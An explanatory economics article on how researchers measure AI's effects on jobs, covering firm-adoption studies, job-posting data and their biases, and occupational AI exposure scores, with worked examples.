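The usual method is difference-in-differences. If employment grew by 6% at firms that adopted AI and by 4% over the same months at firms that didn't, economists estimate that adoption raised employment growth by two percentage points. As with comparisons between occupations, the estimate is right only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI.

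To make this comparison, researchers need to know which firms use AI. BTOS publishes totals rather than the names of firms, so researchers have found other ways to identify AI users.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, customer support specialists, accountants and teachers. In late 2024 they received 25,000 responses from workers at 7,000 workplaces. They counted a workplace as an adopter if its staff said the employer encouraged them to use chatbots, which 43% did. Statistics Denmark then linked the answers to official monthly records of hours, pay and occupation, so the employment results don't depend on anyone's memory.

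In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) matched survey answers from more than 12,000 companies in the European Union and the United States with the companies' accounts.

Other researchers infer AI adoption from job postings and résumés. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, searched job postings for "GenAI integrator" roles, which firms fill to build generative AI into their work. They then tracked employment at more than 280,000 US firms through the résumés of 65 million workers. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used résumés both to detect adoption and to track employment. They identified employees who had developed AI applications, then used a language model to extract what each application did.

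Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, used firms' payments to measure AI adoption. Two of them work at Ramp and the third at Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. They then divided adopters by AI spending per employee in those three months. The top third, the heavy spenders, averaged about $34 per employee a month, and the rest averaged less than $3.

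| Study | Adopters | Compared with | Effect on adopters' employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that encourage chatbot use | Workplaces that don't | None; rules out changes above 2% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US firms advertising for AI integrators | Firms that don't | Sharp fall in junior jobs; senior jobs kept growing |
| Hampole and colleagues | US firms whose staff build AI applications | Firms with less of this work | Faster growth overall; exposed occupations lost share |
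| Aldasoro and colleagues | EU firms that report using AI | Firms whose US peers use AI less | No fall |
| Kharazian and colleagues | US firms that pay for AI | Firms that adopt later | Light spenders: none; heavy spenders: up 10% |

These methods identify different firms as AI adopters. A business that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff would count as an adopter in the payment data, but it would probably never advertise for an AI integrator. Firms that do advertise for one are likely to be larger and have more ambitious plans. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job postings capture the use of general tools such as chatbots well, because workers need no specialist skills to use them.

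### Did the adopters employ fewer people?

The Danish study has the best employment data and the clearest null result. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not differ from others in total hours, hiring, departures or the share of young workers. The same was true of employers that also provided their own chatbot and trained people to use it.

Early-career jobs have fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, much as they have in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard examined whether the firms using AI were responsible. The early-career share of employment had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of around 8%. Their data are consistent with a fall of at most 0.33 points at adopting workplaces. Since 43% of workplaces were adopters, adoption could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, which is a little under a quarter of the overall fall. Their best estimate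 is close to zero.

The workers' answers suggest why employment held up. About 85% of those using chatbots said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Few workers saved enough time to make a colleague unnecessary. Even where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided a chatbot and training, only 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

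This result has two important limits. First, the records end in December 2024, when firms mostly used chatbots that answered questions, and few had agents that could complete long pieces of work. Second, the comparison group also used AI. At workplaces with no encouragement, tools or training, 41% of workers had tried chatbots at work and 7% used them daily. The study therefore compares heavier AI use with lighter use, which would make any effect look smaller.

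Hampole and colleagues used data from 2010 to 2023, so they examined older forms of AI, but their study helps explain how a firm can replace work with AI and still grow. They measured how closely each firm's AI applications resembled the tasks in each of its occupations. Where AI could do more of an occupation's tasks on average, that occupation shrank as a share of the firm's employment. A large increase in this average (one standard deviation) reduced the share by about 14.5% over five years. But occupations shrank less when AI's effects were concentrated in a few tasks, leaving employees more time for the others. Software that files expense reports, for example, removes only one chore, while a customer service chatbot affects most of what a service agent does.

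The adopting firms also grew faster, which created jobs even in the exposed occupations. After combining all three effects, the economists found that high-paid, heavily exposed jobs had slightly increased their share of total employment. AI could do little of the work in food preparation, but those jobs lost share because restaurants and similar employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

The American studies contradict each other on junior workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms after they adopted generative AI. Kharazian and colleagues found that entry-level employment rose by 12% at firms that spent heavily on AI and did not change significantly at those that spent little.

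Firm size may explain part of the disagreement. Before adopting AI, the heavy spenders averaged only 27 employees, while the light spenders averaged 193. If the firms that advertise for AI integrators are mostly large, growth at small adopters and cuts at large ones would match what executives reported in the CFO Survey. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The timing of the fall in junior jobs is also a problem for Hosseini and Lichtinger's interpretation. According to AI World, junior hiring at their adopters slowed from the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Few firms could have reorganised their work around generative AI so soon. Either these firms were acting on what they expected AI to do, or something else was already reducing their junior hiring.

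### Growing firms adopt first

Firms that adopted AI already differed from those that didn't. In the Ramp data, the typical heavy spender had grown by 8.9% in the year before adoption, compared with 1.6% for the typical firm that never adopted. Venture capital investors had backed 34% of adopters but under 10% of the others. In a simple comparison of the two groups, growth that was already under way would look like an effect of AI.

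Kharazian and colleagues tried to solve this by comparing adopters with firms that would adopt later and spend similar amounts, which removes much but not all of the difference. Among heavy spenders, total employment differed significantly between the two groups in three of the 11 pre-adoption months they checked. Chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 such months.

The size of the effect is also suspicious. A firm with 27 employees that spends $34 per employee a month pays about $11,000 a year for AI. A 10% increase in employment is nearly three more people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at the average salary in these firms. It seems more likely that a startup raises money from investors, then hires people and buys AI tools at around the same time, though AI could conceivably make a small software company so much more productive that it hires three people. Comparing the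 startup with a firm that will adopt AI next year doesn't rule this out, because that firm may not have raised its money yet. The growth was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and internet companies. The study's claim to counter predictions of broad job loss therefore goes well beyond its evidence.

Two of the other studies deal with this problem by using an instrument, something that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but is otherwise unrelated to its growth. Hampole and colleagues used the universities from which each firm had traditionally hired. If the university where a bank usually recruits begins to produce many AI specialists, the bank can adopt AI more cheaply than a rival that recruits elsewhere, through no merit of its own. With this instrument, AI adoption still led to growth in employment, and its estimated effects on firms' growth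 were about 30% larger than in the simple comparison. The method would fail if those universities also began to produce better graduates in other fields.

Aldasoro and colleagues assigned each European firm the rate of AI use among similar American firms. A European firm's own success can't be the reason its American counterparts adopted AI. They found that AI raised productivity by 4% and did not reduce employment. The method handles differences between firms more convincingly than booms that affect a whole industry. If demand for an industry's products is growing on both sides of the Atlantic, American firms may adopt AI while European firms hire, and the hiring would then look like an effect of AI.

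### Jobs lost outside the adopting firm

A firm that adopts AI can also add jobs by taking business from competitors, which then cut theirs. Suppose two companies share a market and employ 100 people each. One adopts AI, lowers its prices and wins customers from the other, so it grows to 110 employees while the other shrinks to 80. A study comparing them would find that the adopter's employment growth was 30 percentage points higher, even though total employment in the market fell from 200 to 190.

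Humlum and Vestergaard argue that this problem can't be large in Denmark, because an adopting firm takes work from its competitors by growing, and the Danish adopters did not grow. They also checked the whole economy and found that the 11 exposed occupations together kept a steady 20% of all hours worked. This reasoning supports their finding of no effect, but it doesn't apply to the Ramp study, where the firms that spent heavily on AI did grow. Those firms may have added some of their new jobs by taking work from firms that spent less on AI.

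These comparisons also leave out freelancers, because they aren't on the payroll. A company could replace all of its freelance writers with AI, and a study of its headcount would find no change. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) examined what Ramp's customers paid to online freelance marketplaces. Firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT later adopted AI more intensively and spent less on freelancers. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI. It's hard to say how much of the work AI took over, since firms may have stopped having some of it done.

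### Cutting jobs before adopting AI

Difference-in-differences also assumes that adoption comes before any effect on jobs. Say a company with 100 employees plans to introduce AI agents in January 2026, so it stops replacing people who leave in mid-2025. By December it has 95 employees, and it still has 95 after introducing the agents. A study that measures change from the month before adoption would find that AI had no effect.

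Firms that don't adopt AI during the study period may also cut hiring because of what they expect from it. If adopters and non-adopters both reduce hiring by 10%, the difference between them is zero. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would push their estimates towards zero, and mention such hiring freezes as one possible reason for the fall in early-career jobs across Denmark. Their argument about competitors doesn't rule this out, because firms that act on expectations can cut jobs even if adopters' employment never changes.

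The problem could be worse for Kharazian and colleagues, who compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that were about to. If the firms about to adopt were holding back on hiring in preparation, the adopters would seem to be growing even if their employment hadn't changed. In the randomised experiment, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities kept their hiring plans, which suggests that firms may not often hold back in this way. However, the experiment recorded employers' plans, not their later hiring.

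## What can job postings reveal?

Job postings should show displacement before payroll records do, even at firms that have not yet adopted AI. In the United States, postings for the occupations most exposed to AI fell further than those for other occupations after spring 2022, then recovered faster from 2025. Economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

Researchers use job postings to track both AI adoption and demand for work that AI might do. An advertisement for a machine-learning engineer suggests that a firm is adopting AI, while a fall in advertisements for bookkeepers could be a sign of displacement.

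### How an advertisement becomes data

Many US studies use data from Lightcast, a company that gathers job advertisements from employers' websites, job boards and sites that copy listings from elsewhere. Others use listings from the job site Indeed or from the National Labor Exchange (NLx), another large collection of online advertisements.

Suppose an insurer needs four people to work from home handling claims. It advertises for a "Claims Associate" on its own website and two job boards. In the advertisement, the company calls itself "an AI-powered insurer", asks for a year's experience and lists three tasks: writing to customers, updating claim files and taking calls from distressed customers.

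The data company first has to find the advertisement, and there would be none if the insurer had asked its staff to recommend friends instead. Software then removes duplicates. Identical copies are easy to match, but a recruitment agency might reword the text and leave out the insurer's name, and the data would then count the same job twice. The insurer might also list the remote job separately in a dozen states. Software that matches too loosely merges different vacancies. Even if the software works perfectly, the insurer's four vacancies count as one posting.

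Next, the software assigns each posting an occupation. The title "claims associate" could mean a clerk who processes claims, an adjuster who decides them or a customer service agent. AI can do different amounts of the work in each occupation, so assigning the wrong one could move the posting from the exposed group into the comparison group.

Lightcast labels a posting junior or senior only if its title or text clearly indicates that level, and labels everything else intermediate. The insurer's advertisement would be intermediate, even though a recent graduate could get the job. In the Lightcast sample used in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, 87% of postings were intermediate, 7% junior and 6% senior. A comparison of junior and senior postings based on these labels therefore leaves out most advertisements.

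The last step is to extract skills and tasks. Indeed looks for keywords such as "artificial intelligence", "large language models" and "ChatGPT", according to Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026). A keyword search would count the insurer's posting as AI-related because of how the company describes itself, even though the job requires no AI skills. More advanced language processing can consider context. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus*, processed 155 million advertisements to extract occupations, tasks and skills. But a language model can also add a task that claims associates usually do, even though the insurer's posting never mentions it.

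### Advertisements for AI skills

In the 2010s, firms that wanted AI often had to build it, so they advertised for people who could. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) studied US postings from 2010 onwards in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs: Evidence from Online Vacancies*. AI vacancies grew rapidly between 2010 and 2018, driven by establishments whose workers did tasks suited to the AI of the time. As these establishments adopted AI, they reduced hiring for other positions. In an earlier version, *AI and Jobs* (2020), they found no discernible link between AI exposure and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Any displacement was too small, or too fully offset elsewhere, to be detected at that level.

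Today the insurer could subscribe to claims software with AI built in. The software company employs the engineers, and the insurer's existing staff learn to use the product. If 500 insurers buy it, only the software company advertises for AI skills. AI use at a firm that trains its own staff, or isn't hiring at all, doesn't show up in job postings either.

Job postings seem to miss many firms that use AI. In a Federal Reserve note, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) found that 5.5% of firms posted an AI-related job in 2025, while 10% of BTOS respondents said they used AI, even under the survey's old, narrow question. Hosseini and Lichtinger's method has the same limitation because it identifies adopting firms by their "GenAI integrator" postings.

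Postings that mention AI skills are also becoming harder to interpret. According to Axios, 4.2% of all postings on Indeed mentioned AI at the end of 2025, up from 1.9% two years earlier. In software development, the share had passed 47% by April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A keyword count doesn't distinguish an employer that wants an accountant to be comfortable with ChatGPT from one that is building its own AI system.

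Liu and Webber also checked whether firms that asked for AI skills later advertised fewer jobs. They followed about a million firms from September 2023 to November 2025 and compared the share of each firm's postings that required AI skills with its total postings one to 12 months later. They found no fall in total postings. Even if AI caused the whole relationship between the two measures, which they don't claim, it would have raised postings in 2025 by at most 0.13%.

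This is consistent with the earlier finding by Acemoglu and colleagues, who looked at non-AI positions separately. If a bank advertises for ten fewer clerks and ten more engineers, its total number of openings stays the same. Liu and Webber acknowledge that their results could hide large losses in particular occupations.

### Measuring demand for work that AI can do

To look for those losses, economists usually apply difference-in-differences to occupations instead of firms. A simple version is:

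ln(postingsₒₜ) = αₒ + γₜ + β(Highₒ × Postₜ) + εₒₜ

- ln(postingsₒₜ) is the natural logarithm of the number of postings for occupation o in quarter t. Using logarithms means that the equation compares proportional changes, so large occupations don't swamp small ones.
- αₒ is a fixed level for each occupation. It removes lasting differences, such as employers always advertising for more nurses than translators.
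- γₜ is an effect common to all occupations in a quarter, such as a recession that reduces every kind of hiring by the same proportion.
- Highₒ is 1 for occupations where AI could more easily replace people and 0 for the others. Postₜ is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before it. Their product is therefore 1 only for the more replaceable occupations after the release.
- β is the estimated effect, the extra change in postings for the more replaceable occupations.
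- εₒₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

If quarterly postings fall from 1,000 to 704 in the more replaceable occupations and from 1,000 to 800 in the others, the ratio of 704 to 800 is 0.88. β is then ln(0.88), or about −0.13, which economists would report as a relative fall of 12%.

Liu, Wang and Yu (2025) estimated that average effect for the United States in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, using 285 million Lightcast postings from the start of 2018 to mid-2025. They distinguished how useful generative AI is for an occupation's tasks (exposure) from how likely employers are to replace the worker with it (substitution). They then compared occupations with similar exposure but different substitution scores, so that jobs where AI mainly helps people wouldn't obscure the losses in jobs where it replaces them.

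The relative fall in postings grew from 6% in the first year after ChatGPT's release to 18% by the third. It was 18% for positions that didn't require an advanced degree and 20% for those that didn't require extensive experience. Postings fell by 40% in administrative support and 30% in professional services.

Displacement should produce a gap that widens as AI improves. Liu and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two groups' trends before the release. Economists check this with an event study, which replaces the single β with a separate estimate for each quarter. If the estimates before the release are close to zero, the two groups were moving together.

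A New York Fed event study using data from the same supplier found a different pattern. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) ranked occupations by AI exposure, using a measure from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, that combines what AI could do with what people use it for. Postings for more exposed occupations fell relative to others, but the gap began to open before 2022, showed no clear break after ChatGPT's release, and stopped growing after 2023.

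Both results could be right, because the studies compare different occupations. The New York Fed compared exposed occupations with less exposed ones, while Liu and colleagues compared occupations with similar exposure. Postings could have kept falling where AI replaces people and recovered where it helps them, leaving postings for exposed occupations as a whole roughly level after 2023. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it depends on the substitution scores having sorted the occupations correctly.

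The evidence on junior jobs conflicts as well. The New York Fed found that junior and senior postings within highly exposed occupations moved broadly in parallel. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that junior postings fell considerably more than senior ones, but this gap opened in 2021–22 and did not widen suddenly when ChatGPT came out. The occupations' suitability for remote work accounted for the difference. Liu and colleagues identified entry-level jobs from the degree and experience employers asked for, so they could have picked up many jobs not labeled "junior".

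### The hiring boom of 2021–22

Postings rose through 2021, peaked in the second quarter of 2022 and fell throughout 2023. ChatGPT came out about six months after the peak, so almost any comparison that starts in 2022 will show a decline.

The common quarterly effect, γₜ, removes the boom only if the boom was equally large in both groups. Suppose postings for software developers went from 100 in 2019 to 180 in early 2022 and back to 100 in 2024, while postings for electricians went from 100 to 130 and back to 100. From early 2022 to 2024, developers' postings fell by 44% and electricians' by 23%, a 28% fall for developers relative to electricians, even though both had only returned to their 2019 levels.

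Data from before the boom help, and both the New York Fed and Liu and colleagues start in 2018. But an average over several years before the release still includes the boom, and Liu and Webber point out that comparisons over long periods are difficult because the mix of jobs employers advertise online is likely to differ from year to year.

### Changes in what employers ask for

Employers can also keep advertising a job but change what it involves. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* tries to measure this using about 9.4 million Lightcast postings from January 2021 to June 2025. The postings are a 5% random sample of more than 188 million, drawn within each combination of occupation, industry and seniority.

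One language model extracted three to 10 tasks from each job posting. Another rated whether generative AI could at least halve the time each task takes without reducing quality. A task scores 1 if an ordinary AI tool could do this, 0.5 if the tool would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. The posting's exposure is the average of its task scores, with double weight on tasks linked to specialized skills.

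In the insurer's advertisement, writing to customers might score 1, updating claim files 0.5 and taking distressed calls 0. If the tasks are weighted equally, the posting's exposure is 0.5. If the insurer leaves out writing to customers when it next advertises the job, exposure drops to 0.25, although the occupation is the same.

Average exposure across all postings depends on which jobs employers advertise and on what those jobs contain. If w is a job type's share of postings and E is its exposure, the change since the baseline year, 2021, has three parts:

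ΔE = Σ(wₜ − w₀)E₀ + Σw₀(Eₜ − E₀) + Σ(wₜ − w₀)(Eₜ − E₀)

These parts are reallocation between jobs, redesign within jobs, and the interaction when both happen together. Suppose half of all postings are for claims associates, with exposure of 0.5, and half are for nurses, with exposure of 0.1. The average exposure is 0.30. Later, claims associates make up 40% of postings and their exposure falls to 0.4, so the average falls to 0.22. Reallocation contributes −0.04 to the change, redesign −0.05 and the interaction +0.01.

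In the real data, from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, reallocation accounted for 52% of the movement, redesign for 39.5% and the interaction for 8.5%. Reallocation made up 71% among senior postings and 60% among junior postings, where redesign accounted for 18% and the interaction for 22%.

These percentages are shares of a small decline. Average exposure fell less than 4%, from 0.404 before ChatGPT's release to 0.389 afterwards. The decomposition has no comparison group, so it describes how postings changed but doesn't establish that AI caused the change. Reallocation away from exposed senior jobs began in the second quarter of 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

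The timing of the redesign figure fits an AI effect better, because the figure stayed near zero until the third quarter of 2023 and then grew. But employers were starting to use AI to write advertisements around then. If AI drafts describe the same job in different words, measured exposure could change even though the work hasn't. An employer might also stop mentioning letter-writing because everyone now uses a chatbot for it, but still expect the employee to produce the letters.

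### The recovery since 2025

Software development is the most closely watched of the occupations exposed to AI. In US data from Indeed's research group, the Hiring Lab, software development postings rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings overall fell by 7%. Software development postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level, whereas postings overall were about the same as then.

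The 15% increase in software job postings depends on the starting date. Indeed Hiring Lab counts from February 24, 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code. The same index, which the St. Louis Fed publishes as *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, stood at 66.0 on February 7, 2025, with February 2020 as 100. It rose roughly 10% from that day to June 2026.

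Other exposed occupations followed a similar path. Between May 2022 and May 2026, postings tended to fall more in occupations that were more exposed to AI. Between May 2025 and May 2026, however, the most exposed occupations generally recovered most. If coding agents were mainly replacing developers, software postings should have fallen faster once the agents became widely available. Their recovery is therefore evidence against large net displacement in software up to mid-2026, though occupations that had fallen furthest also had the most room to recover.

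The new demand may not help beginners. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some postings counted in both groups. The 71% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of software postings were senior before the increase. If that share was already about 70%, the recovery did not favor senior roles.

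The recovery may also have slowed since. In November, Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) reported that demand for engineers had stalled, based on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Indeed's data cover a broader group of employers, including banks, hospitals and retailers that hire developers.

### Which jobs reach the internet

Online postings overrepresent professional jobs and underrepresent manual ones. LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* compares 11.5 million expired NLx postings with the jobs workers moved into during 2025.

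| Occupation group | Share of postings | Share of job changes |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 14% | 5% |
| Computer and mathematical | 7% | 4% |
| Construction and extraction | 2% | 6% |

Most other groups were within two percentage points. Builders often hire through subcontractors, union halls and personal contacts, while a technology firm may advertise one remote job in dozens of states. The OECD working paper *How well do online job postings match national sources* compared Lightcast data with official vacancies in four English-speaking countries and found a much better match by region than by occupation or sector.

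This imbalance affects headline figures. If employers cut both postings and hires in computer occupations by 20%, total postings would fall by 1.4% but total hires by only 0.8%. The imbalance matters less for difference-in-differences estimates, because αₒ removes any part of it that stays constant over time.

Changes in coverage are a bigger problem. Cajner and Ratner (2016), in *A Cautionary Note on the Help Wanted Online Data*, investigated why an index of US online advertisements rose by only 4% between the end of 2012 and the end of 2015 while official job openings rose by 48%. One cause was that Craigslist, a classified advertising site, began charging employers $25 to post a job in many cities where posting had been free. Advertisements dropped in each group of cities after the change, sometimes sharply. The charges explained about a quarter of the gap.

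In November 2016, Sotherland and Hershbein noted in *Labor Economists Scratch Their Heads At The Curious Case of Craigslist* that online job advertisements had fallen by 15% in a year. Employers kept adding jobs during that time. The public was anxious about machines taking jobs, and an economist who relied on the advertisements alone might have concluded that a wave of automation occurred in 2016.

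Prices don't always affect the number of advertisements this much. Bi, Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues (2026) studied about five million newspaper advertisements from 1900 to 1938 and estimated that a 10% rise in the cost of advertising reduced their number by only 0.9%, though going from free to $25 is a much bigger change than a 10% rise. Lightcast's coverage also seems to have grown. Liu and Webber describe more than 65,000 sources, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* describes more than 220,000. If the added sites carry a different mix of occupations, the comparison between exposed and unexposed jobs would change even if employers behaved the same way.

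### Postings and official vacancies

The official US measure of job vacancies is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers how many jobs they are trying to fill. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Help-Wanted Advertising and Job Vacancies*, JOLTS counts a job as open if a specific position exists, work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside.

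The insurer's four vacancies would count as four in JOLTS, even if it had found candidates by word of mouth, but they count as one in posting data. A restaurant may hire many people through one long-running advertisement, according to the data company Chmura, while advertisements for computer jobs outnumber hires. An advertisement that a firm keeps online only to collect résumés shouldn't count in JOLTS, but a data company can't tell it apart from a real vacancy.

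Despite these differences, postings and official vacancies often move together. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) found a strong correlation between its data and public statistics. Lightcast reports a correlation of 0.87 between its postings and official British vacancies over 10 years. But the American series also tracked each other closely until about 2012 and then diverged.

JOLTS can show whether demand for workers is collapsing overall, and so far it isn't. Employers had 6.5 million openings at the end of December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). By October 2026 they had 7.7 million, the most since May 2024, according to Inside INdiana Business's *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024* (2026). But JOLTS doesn't publish figures by occupation, so it can't settle whether AI is displacing workers.

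More openings don't necessarily mean more hires, because JOLTS counts the jobs open on a given day. If employers advertise 100 new jobs a day and take 40 days to fill each one, 4,000 are open at any time. If they take 50 days, 5,000 are open, an increase of 25% with no extra hires. Indeed's *Global Labor Market and Workforce Trends* (2026) shows that the time from posting to hire has risen in many occupations, to between 38 and 57 days in November 2025, depending on the type of work.

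### When AI writes the advertisement

AI can also raise the number of postings by making them easier to write. In a large experiment on an online labor market, Wiles and Horton (2025, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*) offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post the job, but the number of matches between employers and workers didn't increase.

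The extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring. In an earlier version, *More, but Worse* (2024), Wiles and Horton reported that employers offered an AI draft were 20% more likely to post a job, but those who posted were 18% less likely to hire anyone. Multiplying 1.20 by 0.82 gives 0.98, so total hiring hardly changed. Applicants could previously judge how serious an employer was by the length and detail of a post. MIT Sloan quotes Wiles as saying "AI breaks this relationship", because the AI drafts were all about the same length.

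Suppose AI drafts raise postings in an occupation by 19% without adding any hires, while employers' real demand for workers falls by 16%. Postings would stay about level, because 0.84 × 1.19 is almost 1. Employers of office workers probably started using AI drafts sooner than builders did, so postings may be most inflated in the occupations where economists are looking for displacement. A difference-in-differences study would then underestimate the losses, and part of the recovery in postings since 2025 could be due to AI drafts rather than increased demand for workers.

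It's unclear how large this effect is in the wider economy. The experiment took place in mid-2023, in a market where posting a job commits the employer to very little. A company that needs a manager's approval and a budget before it advertises a permanent job is unlikely to create one just because the posting is easier to write.

### Before the hiring figures arrive

If using AI to draft postings inflates their number, a fall in postings is more informative than no fall. If postings for an occupation exposed to AI fall relative to those for similar occupations, and drop below their pre-boom level, on several sites at once, employers are probably trying to recruit fewer people for that work. AI is a more likely cause if the drop is largest where AI can replace people rather than help them, and if other causes, such as higher interest rates and the retreat from remote work, can't explain it.

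Postings give little advance warning, since at the speeds Indeed recorded, a real fall in postings should reach hires within five to eight weeks. Employment would fall by less than hires. If hires fell by 12%, as postings did in the estimate by Liu and colleagues, an occupation that replaces 40% of its workers each year would be 4.8% smaller after a year than it would otherwise have been. Hires could fall by less than postings, though, because a lot of recruitment happens without a formal vacancy. Cajner and Ratner cite an estimate that 42% of hiring takes place at establishments that had reported no vacancy at the start of the month.

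## What do occupational exposure scores measure, and have they predicted job loss?

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up, or how much of it people already use AI for, not how many jobs will disappear. Most recent scores give fairly similar lists of the most exposed occupations but widely different counts of the workers exposed. Older scores put a quarter to a half of US jobs at risk from offshoring or automation. No losses on that scale followed, although employment grew more slowly in the occupations rated at high risk of automation.

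Economists use these scores to choose which occupations to compare, so a flaw in a score carries over into their results.

### Scoring an occupation from its tasks

Most scores start from O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It covers roughly 900 to 1,000 occupations, depending on the version, and lists about 19,000 tasks they involve. It also includes workers' survey answers about how often they do each task and how relevant it is to their job.

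The most widely used score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They asked whether access to a large language model would at least halve the time a person needs for a task, with no loss of quality. Each task received one of three labels:

- E0: the model would save little time, or the quality would fall.
- E1: the model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, could halve the time.
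- E2: the model alone could not, but it could with extra software that someone might build around it.

(Tasks that depend on images had a separate label, E3, which the researchers merged with E2.) If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, its exposure is:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

E2 tasks get half weight because the software would need further investment. The researchers also published a lower bound, α, that counts only E1, and an upper bound, ζ, that counts E2 in full. Tasks that O\*NET lists as core to an occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones.

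Consider an invented occupation, a museum bookings officer, with five tasks.

| Task | Type | Label | Weight | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer schools' questions by email | Core | E1 | 2/9 | 10% |
| Write schedules for visits | Core | E1 | 2/9 | 10% |
| Match bookings to payments in the museum's records | Core | E2 | 2/9 | 15% |
| Greet groups and show them round | Core | E0 | 2/9 | 60% |
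| Restock the leaflets | Supplemental | E0 | 1/9 | 5% |

The two E1 tasks have a combined weight of 4/9, so α is 0.44. Half of the E2 task's weight adds 1/9, which makes β 0.56. Counting the E2 task in full gives a ζ of 0.67.

A β of 0.56 doesn't mean that AI could do 56% of the job. The officer spends most of the week with visitors, so weighting the tasks by time instead would reduce β to 0.28. The labels also mean that AI could cut the time a task takes by at least half, not that it could eliminate it. If AI did this for all three exposed tasks, the officer would save at least 17.5% of the week, or seven hours out of 40.

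Weighting matters less across the whole economy than in this example. When Eloundou and colleagues weighted tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings, their results did not change significantly.

Using β, the researchers estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, labeled the tasks separately and chose the same label about 66% of the time. The human raters knew a lot about language models but mostly had no experience of the jobs they were rating, which the researchers acknowledge as a basic limitation.

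### Abilities, patents and conversations

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) scored occupations by human abilities instead of tasks, a method described in Steele and Cruz (2026), *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. Felten and colleagues asked 2,000 people online whether each of 10 AI applications, such as translation, image recognition and reading comprehension, could be used for each of 52 abilities listed in O\*NET. An occupation scores highly if it relies on abilities that many of the applications could be used for. The scores are relative, with an average of zero, so they can rank occupations but don't measure what share of a job is exposed.

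Webb (2020) measured occupations' exposure to AI by comparing their tasks with AI patents. He extracted verb-object pairs from the patents' titles and searched for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. A patent for "detecting leaks", for example, would raise the exposure of an occupation whose tasks include finding leaks. This method doesn't require anyone to judge what AI can do, but it depends on what companies choose to patent.

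A third approach uses records of what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches anonymised conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) used it to build a score they call observed exposure. A task counts only if it appears often enough in work-related use and Eloundou and colleagues had rated it at least 0.5. It then scores between 0.5 and 1, depending on how often people delegate the task to Claude instead of working through it together:

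Task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × share of use that is automated

Suppose many people use Claude at work to answer emails like the museum officer's, and 40% of that use is automated. The task then scores 0.7. If hardly anyone uses Claude for the other four tasks, they score zero. The officer spends 10% of their time on emails, so the occupation's observed exposure is 7%, compared with a β of 56%.

Language models could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33%, based on use in late 2025. Coverage was highest for computer programmers, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, were in occupations with no coverage.

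Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analyzed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. They separated the user's goal from the AI's action. If someone asks how to repair a pump, the goal is to repair equipment and the action is to explain something. They matched both to 332 types of work activity and counted only those that made up at least 0.05% of use. An activity contributed more to an occupation's score if Copilot usually completed the request and could help with a large part of the activity.

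| Score | Based on | Occupations at or near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Ratings of tasks | Telephone operators, telemarketers |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Ratings of abilities | Genetic counselors, financial examiners |
| Webb | Patent titles | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Claude use and task ratings | Computer programmers, customer service representatives |
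| Tomlinson and colleagues | Copilot use | Interpreters and translators, writers |

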